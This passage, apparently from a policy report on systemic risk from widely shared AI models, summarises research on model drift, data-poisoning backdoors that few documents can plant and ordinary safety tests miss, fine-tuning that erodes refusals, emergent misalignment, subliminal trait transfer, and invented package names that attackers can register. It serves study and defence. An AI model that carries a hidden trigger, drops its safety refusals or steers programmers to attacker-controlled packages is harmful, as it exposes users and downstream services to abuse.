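Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured how large such changes can be. They put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Some of their results for GPT-4 were:

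| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly told prime numbers from other numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answered medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Wrote code that ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed once the researchers removed non-code text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Directly answered sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer | 21.0% | 5.0% |

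GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same three months.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the results, which seemed to show GPT-4 getting worse, measured its behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt) and not its capability (what it can do with a suitable one). Chen and colleagues' own data largely support this. The June version called almost 99% of the numbers composite (not prime), and because half of them were, it scored about 50%. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%.

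The June version put formatting marks around the code it wrote, probably to display it neatly on a screen, and the marks stopped the code from running. Without the marks, the code was better than the earlier version's.

This is a good reply to anyone who thought GPT-4 had lost its abilities, but it does little to help a company like Cedar, because products inherit a model's behaviour as well as its abilities. A program that runs a model's code directly stops working when the formatting changes, however good the code is. An update that improves the model can therefore break software that relied on its old behaviour.

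Average scores can also understate how much a model's answers change. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. On 1,000 such questions, 122 answers would change and 42 fewer would be correct. Between 42 and 82 answers would go from right to wrong, partly offset by up to 40 that went from wrong to right. A nurse who had learned to trust the app on one subject might now get wrong answers there, even though average accuracy had fallen only slightly.

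Some variation is chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 with an opinion survey. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. They chose their tasks to show that large changes can happen, not to give a balanced picture of the models. *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers to 21 standard benchmarks daily or monthly, found mostly small shifts, below 5% according to Chen and colleagues.

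Later models have also changed while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper adds that none of these studies states how small a change its measurements could detect.

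Cedar would have the same difficulty with its own tests. Suppose it reruns the same 500 medical questions every week, and the app normally gets 2% wrong. An update that raises the error rate to 3% would produce about 15 mistakes instead of 10, but an unchanged model would also make 15 or more mistakes roughly one week in twelve. Cedar would need thousands of questions to spot the difference reliably, or it could look for individual answers that had changed.

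Cedar's best protection is to use a dated version of the model, if Alder offers one, and to test the next version before switching. Chen and colleagues could make their comparison because OpenAI still offered both versions. Staying on a dated version postpones the change, but the old version's faults remain until Cedar switches. Only Alder can alter the weights, though Cedar can reword its standing instructions, strip out unwanted formatting, add checks or buy from another provider. Chen and colleagues put their own questions to services that businesses were using, so the changes they found were real, but they did not link any of them to harm to a person.

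### Corrupted training data

Alder trains its model partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In an attack known as data poisoning, an attacker plants documents there in the hope that Alder will collect them. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase (the trigger) sets off. A backdoor in Alder's model would be present in every product that calls the model, and in every copy of the weights until later training removed it.

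Researchers used to measure the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look fairly safe. At that share, an attack on a model trained on 260 billion tokens would need 260 million poisoned ones, which is a lot of text to plant unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share matters. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and several research institutions.

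Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more training text, as they would in practice, but the researchers fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. The mild backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

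The same pattern held in fine-tuning. In experiments with a model from Meta's Llama family, Souly and colleagues found that the attack depended on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly affected it. Size alone therefore gives Alder little protection, and training on more web text gives attackers more places to plant documents.

These models were far smaller than those in the EU's systemic-risk class. By the formula 6 × P × D, training the largest took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant across the sizes Souly and colleagues tried. That may hold for larger models, but nobody has shown it for one like Alder's. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and a backdoor that made a model take a series of harmful actions might need more examples.

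A larger gap is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive the further training that developers do between pre-training and release, partly to make a model refuse dangerous requests. In one of their experiments, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They describe earlier research as inconclusive. One group found that gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors last better in larger models, but had not inserted them during pre-training. The study therefore shows that an attacker needs surprisingly few documents, but not whether a backdoor would reach Cedar's app.

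If the base model did have a backdoor, Cedar would have little chance of finding it, because safety tests use ordinary requests, which a model with a backdoor handles normally. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by fine-tuning a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their usual test, the model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of requests, close to the original model's 1.8%. When they added the backdoor's trigger, the rate rose to 63.3%.

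Alder is better placed to deal with a fault because it can filter its training data and examine the model's inner workings. Cedar can only limit the damage, for example by filtering the app's output. A filter can stop gibberish or instructions for making a weapon, whatever caused them, though it would probably miss a plausible but wrong dose.

### Fine-tuning that weakens safety training

When Birch fine-tunes a copy of Alder's model, it starts with all of Alder's weights, including any faults in them. It also starts with Alder's safety training, the further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Birch may assume this protection is part of what it bought.

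Qi and colleagues tested that assumption with two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset used to train models to discuss images. Nobody designed these datasets to cause harm. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful score.

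| Model | Fine-tuned on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety got worse in every case after a single pass through the data. Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The new training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or helpfulness and caution may conflict, so that thousands of examples of doing what the user asks make the model more willing to comply with any request. Training in larger steps, or on fewer examples at a time, generally reduced safety more.

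The protections weakened unevenly. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more easily than others, in both models and with all the datasets. Two companies working independently might therefore weaken the same protections.

Birch's modified model kept the knowledge in Alder's model but lost some of the training that prevented its use, so strictly speaking Birch did not inherit a fault. Both companies contributed to the result, because the modified model could not explain how to commit a fraud if Alder's model had never learned how.

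Birch can easily detect the damage by running the same safety test before and after fine-tuning, but it may not think to, because a medical company naturally tests medical answers. Repairing the damage is harder. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250, 500 and 1,000 examples, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. All three rates are well above the original 5.5%, and using the most examples did not give the best result. The researchers had expected some gap to remain, because simply imitating refusals may not match the more elaborate training the model originally received.

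If Birch fine-tunes the model through Alder's API, Alder can add refusal examples to the training and test the result before Birch uses it. If Birch has downloaded the weights, Alder can only ask Birch to do these things, for instance in the licence.

The figures come from two 2023 models and may be too high or too low for today's models. They count harmful answers but don't measure how much damage each answer would do. The loss may not matter much for Cedar's customers, because a nurse is unlikely to ask a medical app for malware. It would matter more in an app open to the public, such as Qi and colleagues' example of a homework helper for schoolchildren.

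### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in areas the training didn't cover, an effect called emergent misalignment. If Birch's medical data contained a lot of reckless advice about doses, Birch would expect the model to give bad advice about doses, but the model might also start recommending fraud to someone who asked about money.

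Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why a model answers some questions badly after narrow fine-tuning and others normally. They found that the model's activations before fine-tuning, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a question, could predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. The base model thus seems to influence where the damage appears. If so, different companies that fine-tune the same model on flawed data might see it fail on similar questions, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this across companies.

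They also found that the narrow training shifted the model's activations in partly similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated questions. That would help explain why training on one subject affects the model's answers on others.

Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules, but every run that learned the narrow task well also caused the wider damage, so Birch probably cannot avoid the problem by changing its learning schedule. It would do better to check its data and then test the finished model on subjects far from medicine. In all of this laboratory work, researchers set out to produce the effect. The results show that a developer's narrow tests can miss a broad fault, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning creates one.

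### Learning from another model's output

In distillation, Birch trains its own model on answers that Alder's model has written. Ordinary mistakes passed on this way are visible in the answers. If Alder's model confuses two medicines, a pharmacist who reads the answers can find and remove the error.

Some traits may pass invisibly from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Nothing in its output mentioned cats. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these numbers, it sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal and even made cat puns. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

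The researchers found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. They also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and another group later reproduced it in one of Google's Gemma models.

Cloud and colleagues also reported that the transfer depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. This is plausibly because the two start from the same weights, so adjustments that help the student imitate the teacher's numbers also make it more like the teacher in other ways. In a model with different weights, the same adjustments would have a different effect.

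The danger is therefore greatest for companies that build on Alder's model. Birch fine-tunes a copy of that model, so it could pick up hidden traits if its training text was written by another version of the same model. If a rival trained its own model from scratch on that text, its model would still pick up the visible mistakes, but probably not the hidden traits.

The effect may also depend on Birch's fine-tuning method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. If that is right, Birch could avoid the problem by using another method, at a higher cost. But the paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its API fine-tunes models. The argument is therefore hard to check for the OpenAI models, where Cloud and colleagues saw the effect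 most reliably.

A preference for cats is harmless, and nobody has linked a real accident to subliminal learning. But a dangerous trait could spread the same way, and reading or filtering the training data might not reveal it. Birch would have to test the student itself for unwanted behaviour. It should also record which model wrote its data, so it can trace the problem if Alder later finds a fault in the teacher.

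### How far derived models extend

A single base model can have hundreds of descendants. Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing AI models, lets people who upload a model state which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these statements to draw family trees from a dataset of 1.86 million models.

One Granite 3.1 language model from IBM has 146 descendants across five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 are quantizations, which are copies that store the weights less precisely to save memory, and 5 are fine-tuned versions. Only two of the fine-tuned versions have offspring of their own, and one has many more descendants than the other. A fault introduced in that version would reach much of the family without being in IBM's original. The deepest lineages on the platform run to nearly 40 generations.

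Most people do not use models many generations removed from the base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of Hugging Face downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, but only 7% went to models that had been modified two or more times. A model's 30th-generation descendant may be listed on the site but rarely used.

A family tree shows only which models could have inherited a fault. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions, including their licences, languages and tasks, but did not test how the models behave. Related models had more similar descriptions than unrelated ones, but two models with the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Developers evidently tend to change a model in similar ways, for example by narrowing it from many languages to English. So a fault in Alder's French might disappear from most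 of its descendants, while a fault that fine-tuning commonly creates could appear in many of them.

Developers who adapt a model pass on its weights more reliably than information about it. Most models in these families have a model card, a page that describes what the model is for, how well it works and what can go wrong. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of the derived models have cards whose wording suggests a program wrote them. In about 15% of cases, the derived model has a different licence from its parent, often a looser one, so it may lack restrictions that Alder placed on the use of the original.

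If Alder's model card warned that the model confuses two medicines, Cedar might never see the warning, because it chose a version three steps removed from the original. Cedar can trace the links back to the original and read its card, but only where people chose to declare them. Laufer and colleagues could count only declared relationships, so the real model families are probably larger. Alder also has no complete list of the people it would need to warn.

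### Invented software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public collections such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes call for packages that do not exist. The download usually just fails, but if a criminal notices the invented name and publishes a malicious package under it, the next programmer who follows the model's suggestion will install it.

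Here the fault ends up in the product's own code. If Cedar used a coding assistant based on Alder's model to write a booking system, the bad package would get in even if the system itself contained no AI. It would stay there until somebody at Cedar removed it, even after Alder had corrected the model.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7% of cases the package did not exist. They invented 205,474 different names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented 5.2% of their packages on average, compared with 21.7% for the open models.

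An attacker needs a package name that the model will invent again. To see how often this happens, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Most invented names were therefore repeatable, and anyone with access to the model could find them by asking ordinary programming questions.

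The percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. Only 7% of the output in this experiment contained an explicit command to install a package. The researchers also asked each model which packages its code or the task required, so the 19.7% partly measures how models answer that question. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 24.7% across eight models writing Python, or 32.3% without a correction for components that come with Python and need no download.

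Rates also vary with the model, its size and the programming language, according to earlier research summarised in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026). *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examined code from real conversations with chatbots, found signs that newer models invent fewer packages and that the names they do invent mostly appear only once, which makes them of little use to an attacker. The figures from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how often a leading model invents packages today.

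Cedar's programmers can do more about this fault than about most others. Checking that a package exists stops working once an attacker has published one under the invented name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it is missing from the public collection, or if somebody first registered it after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The model cannot have learned about a package registered after that date. A better check, then, would be to hold back every package newer than the model's data until a person had reviewed it. This would delay some good new packages, but probably not many.

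Developers can also reduce the number of invented packages by giving the model reference material to consult as it writes code. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, this lowered the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, which is still too high for anyone to install packages unchecked.

A test outside the laboratory shows that people do install packages whose names a model invented. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and looked for invented names that came up repeatedly. One was "huggingface-cli", a slightly wrong name for a real tool. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times over the next three months. Automated systems may account for some of those downloads, so the number of people who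 followed a model's bad advice is unknown. A criminal could have registered the name first and used it to distribute malicious code.

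## When many services depend on the same few models

Services built on the same model can also fail together. This correlated failure differs from inheriting faults, because each can occur without the other. If two apps inherit the same weakness in French but only one has French-speaking users, that weakness won't make them fail together. Apps built on rival companies' models will both stop if the models run in the same data centre and it loses power, even if the apps share no inherited fault.

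### A hundred services that each fail 5% of the time

Suppose 100 services each fail on 5% of days. On average, five fail per day, whether or not they have anything in common. What changes is how far the number on a typical day strays from five, which the standard deviation measures:

SD = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of services, p is the chance that any one of them fails, and ρ is the correlation between any two, from 0 if they fail independently to 1 if they always fail together.

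| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 21.8 |

If 100 services each fail on an average of one day in 20, and their failures are independent, a few will fail on almost every day, but 20 or more will fail together on only about one day in ten million. If they always fail together, all 100 will fail on about one day in 20, and none will fail on the other days. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of services more than triples the standard deviation of the number that fail each day, compared with independent failures.

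Cedar can't see this difference in its own records, because its app fails on 5% of days in either case. It therefore has little reason to pay extra for a model that its competitors don't use. A regulator has to consider that people usually try another service when one fails. The chance that five services all fail on the same day is about one in three million if they fail independently, but one in 20 if they share a single cause of failure.

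The argument depends on harm growing faster than the number of services that fail at once. If every failure did the same fixed amount of damage, total harm over the years would be the same whether services failed together or separately. A hundred film-recommendation apps could go down together without much trouble, but simultaneous failures of triage tools at a hundred hospitals would cause serious problems.

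### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Many organisations may also use one algorithm to make the same kind of decision, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy a region's crop if every field grows the same plant. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can cause harm even under normal conditions.

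In their main model, two companies each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each company can rank the applicants with its own reviewers or with a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The companies choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

If both companies use the algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the second name on the list, because its competitor has already taken the first. Its own reviewers would give it a separate list. Under many standard assumptions, when two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is better on average than the second name. A company therefore loses the benefit of a second opinion when it switches to the shared algorithm.

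If the algorithm is accurate enough, it makes up for this loss, so each company switches to it. But when the company that goes first chooses more accurately, it leaves its competitor a weaker group to choose from. It ignores this harm because the harm falls on the competitor. When both companies do this to each other, both can end up worse off.

As an example, suppose there are three applicants, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either company. A company's own reviewers put the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, a company's average hire is worth:

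| | Competitor uses its own reviewers | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own reviewers | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Company uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

For each company, the algorithm is the better choice whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 1.239 instead of 1.241. The best applicant goes unhired 12.4% of the time instead of 11.6%, even though the algorithm is more accurate than either company's reviewers.

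That loss is tiny, and the losses in published examples are also small. In one example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, the loss is about 4%. In another, with three companies, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also describe a standard model in which sharing makes no difference, and show that under some assumptions a company does better with its competitor's list. If the algorithm is far better than the reviewers, everyone gains from using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare.

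### The same people rejected everywhere

If 100 recruitment tools each wrongly reject 5% of good applicants and their mistakes are independent, almost no one is rejected by all of them. If the tools share a model and make the same mistakes, the average error rate is still 5%, but the same 5% of good applicants are rejected by every tool. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this kind of result outcome homogenization. They also proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with a model or training data in common are more likely to produce the same outcomes.

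A case from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book on algorithms shows how this might look to an applicant. One employer after another rejected Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that more people are shut out of work when employers all use the same algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whichever algorithms the employers use. When employers share a ranking, a company whose first choice has taken another job can hire the next person on the list. Using different algorithms can also leave a good applicant jobless, for instance if every company ranks that person second behind a different favourite.

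How sharing one algorithm affects a particular group, such as an ethnic minority, depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude a whole group, while using a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, only a mixture could exclude a whole group. Hedden and Raghavan find neither assumption obviously more realistic.

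Their reply is strong for hiring, where jobs are limited, but much weaker where people aren't competing for the outcome. If every medical app misses the same rare disease, no other patient gets a diagnosis as a result. Borrowers who meet a bank's standard may not be competing for a fixed number of loans either.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Services could reduce this risk by using models from different companies, but only if those models make different mistakes. In 2023, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues reported homogeneous outcomes among deployed machine-learning systems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two large language models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

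| Source of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often, but a company's name doesn't reliably predict agreement. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

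More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The EU's definition of systemic risk requires a risk to be specific to the most capable models. If the best models share more of their errors, correlated failure fits that definition better than an ordinary mistake does.

Models can agree more often when they are wrong and still share fewer mistakes in total. Suppose two older models both miss the same 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 40% of those, so they share a mistake on 4% of all questions. If two newer models both miss the same 4% and give the same wrong answer on 70% of those, they share a mistake on 2.8% of all questions.

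Part of the agreement may also come from the questions. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so good models may choose them more often. If the official answer to a question is itself wrong, accurate models will all appear to make the same mistake. Multiple-choice tests also provide little evidence about long answers or tasks with many steps.

In a setting closer to real use, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each employer chose applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all employers used the same model and the same job description, 75% would get none. When each employer picked one of the models at random, about 20% still got none. Some of those applicants may have been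 unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't measure unfair rejections.

A second simulation, in which each employer could hire only one person, gave more mixed results. Employers that all used the same language model were less likely to hire the best applicants than employers that used a variety of models. But the applicants they hired tended to get jobs they preferred, because they had more offers to choose from. Employers did best when they used the latest models from five companies, because those models' accuracy outweighed their tendency to make more similar mistakes than a random selection of models.

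*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. On some of these every model chose the same answer, while on others the models disagreed.

For tasks with no correct answer, the evidence depends on what researchers compare. In the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models made much more similar choices than people did, even when agreeing brought no benefit. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which examined code from data-science contests, found that AI assistants seemed to standardise programming style while approaches to the problems stayed varied. A common coding style is mostly harmless, though a flaw in a standard piece of code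 could still end up in many programs.

### When the supplier stops

Services that share a supplier can also fail together when that supplier stops working, even if its model gives good answers. For example, on 16 July 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers several models, got more errors than usual for about four and a half hours. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), 1.4% of requests failed on average, with a peak of 30.85%.

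GitHub traced the problem to an unnamed model provider, and service recovered once that provider fixed it. Users could avoid the errors by choosing another model. GitHub's *Disruption with Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) records similar trouble in Copilot on 8 June, and its *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) records trouble with Fable 5 again on 30 July. These failures spread from a supplier to another company's product, but they were short and alternatives remained available.

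A government order caused a longer interruption. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to it and to a related model, Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the method minor and said other public models could find the same software flaws.

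The order covered only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The best-documented effect on another company's service is again at Copilot. GitHub (2026) announced on 12 June that it had suspended Fable 5 across all Copilot products, while Anthropic's other models remained available there. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that two cloud services, Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry, were also affected. That is plausible, since Anthropic disabled the model for all its customers, but the source is an industry news site rather than the companies themselves.

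The model was three days old, so few companies can have depended on it, and older models could do much of the same work. Suspending a model that hospitals had used for two years would be a harder test. The suspension could also happen again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

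### Warnings from financial authorities

Financial regulators already watch for companies that too many banks rely on. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis, named dependence on a few AI suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. The FSB separately listed the danger that AI could make markets move together. This could happen even with reliable suppliers, for example if many funds' models recommended selling the same shares on the same day.

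In October 2025 the FSB reported that a small number of companies supply the specialised chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models behind generative AI. According to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*, the FSB also found that monitoring by financial authorities was at an early stage and that gaps in the data were holding it back. Two banks may buy from different software companies without knowing that both products use the same model.

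Warnings grew sharper in 2026, when Bailey (2026) cautioned about the risks from frontier AI in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes Bailey's advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey was mainly worried about cyberattacks in which AI helps the attacker, and the shared weakness there could be an ordinary cloud company that serves hundreds of banks. His letter is therefore weaker evidence about banks that share a faulty language model than it may first appear.

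According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, European Central Bank research from November 2026 found that a common technology could expose institutions to the same risks even if they used it for different tasks, such as credit scoring and fraud detection.

### Faster fixes, spare models and second opinions

Dependence on one model also has advantages. If Alder corrects an error that makes its model confuse two medicines, every product that calls the model through the API can improve on the same day. If a hundred companies each used a separate model, each would have to find and fix its own errors, and some never would. This advantage is smaller for downloaded models, because old copies keep the fault until their users replace them. Hedden and Raghavan write that discrimination may also be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm makes all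 the decisions.

Companies can also keep a second model ready, as GitHub does. This works well for outages, since two suppliers are less likely to fail at the same time than one is to fail alone. Instructions written for Alder's model may not work with a rival's, so Cedar should test its medical app on the spare model in advance. A spare also helps less if everyone chooses the same one, because when Alder's model stops, a hundred services may send all their traffic to one competitor and overload it.

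Combining models prevents fewer wrong answers when the models tend to make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% when they always err together. In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, though some of it may have come from weaker models outvoting the best one.

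For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but it was hard to know which model to believe. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a single algorithm that combines many others could do at least as well as keeping them separate, though they are unsure whether companies could build one in practice.

Cedar could instead ask two models and send the question to a pharmacist whenever they disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions with four possible answers. If their errors were independent, they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3% of questions. If they were both wrong on 5% of questions and agreed on 60% of those, as in the Helm results, the figure would be 3%. The check would still catch most errors, but it would miss about nine times as many as if the errors were independent.

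Using one model to grade another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models reach conflicting decisions about the same people. Developers could in principle look for such models, but at present a company that wants the most accurate model usually has only a few to choose from, and its competitors want the same ones.

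### Evidence of harm so far

None of this research documents systemic harm from services that share a general-purpose model. Tests of hundreds of models on thousands of questions provide good evidence that language models make the same mistakes, but there is much less evidence about the consequences. The hiring results come from simulations, the Copilot failures lasted hours and affected one product, and the financial authorities were warning about what might happen in the future. Behm's case concerns one person and a hiring test that predates today's language models.

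The lack of recorded harm is only modestly reassuring, because little of the harm would be visible. An outage is obvious, but an applicant rejected by twenty employers using the same model sees only twenty separate rejections. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that lower-quality decisions could persist for years without any sudden event drawing attention to them. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but according to Kim and colleagues, researchers have studied relatively little about what happens when several employers share one.

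## Why regulators act on the model and not only on each service

The case for placing duties on Alder, the model's developer, depends on the claim that Alder can deal with some faults better than its customers can. It is not enough that the customers' products share faults, because the EU could instead have required every company that builds on the model to make its own product safe. Such a law could in principle make each of a hundred companies check for the shared faults.

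Two invented faults in Cedar's medical app show when that is true. In the first, Alder's model confuses two medicines with similar names, only when someone asks in Portuguese. The cause lies somewhere in the training data, and Cedar doesn't know about the fault because it tested the app in English and French. In the second, a programmer at Cedar has added a standing instruction to give the usual adult dose unless the user mentions a child. A nurse on a children's ward may not think to mention that the patient is a child, and the app would then give the adult dose.

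The argument for regulating Alder has five premises:

| Premise | Confused medicines | Bad instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The fault arises in the base model | Yes | No, Cedar wrote it |
| Downstream developers can't inspect or repair its source | Yes, Cedar sees only the answers | No, Cedar can delete the line |
| One correction helps every service | Yes, every product that calls the model | No, only Cedar's app |
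| The model's developer can prevent it at the lowest cost | Probably | No, Alder would have to read every customer's instructions |
| Authorities can deal with it by supervising a few developers | Yes | No, they would have to look at Cedar |

All five hold for the first fault and none for the second. Many real faults lie somewhere in between.

### The law's own reasoning, and what developers disclose

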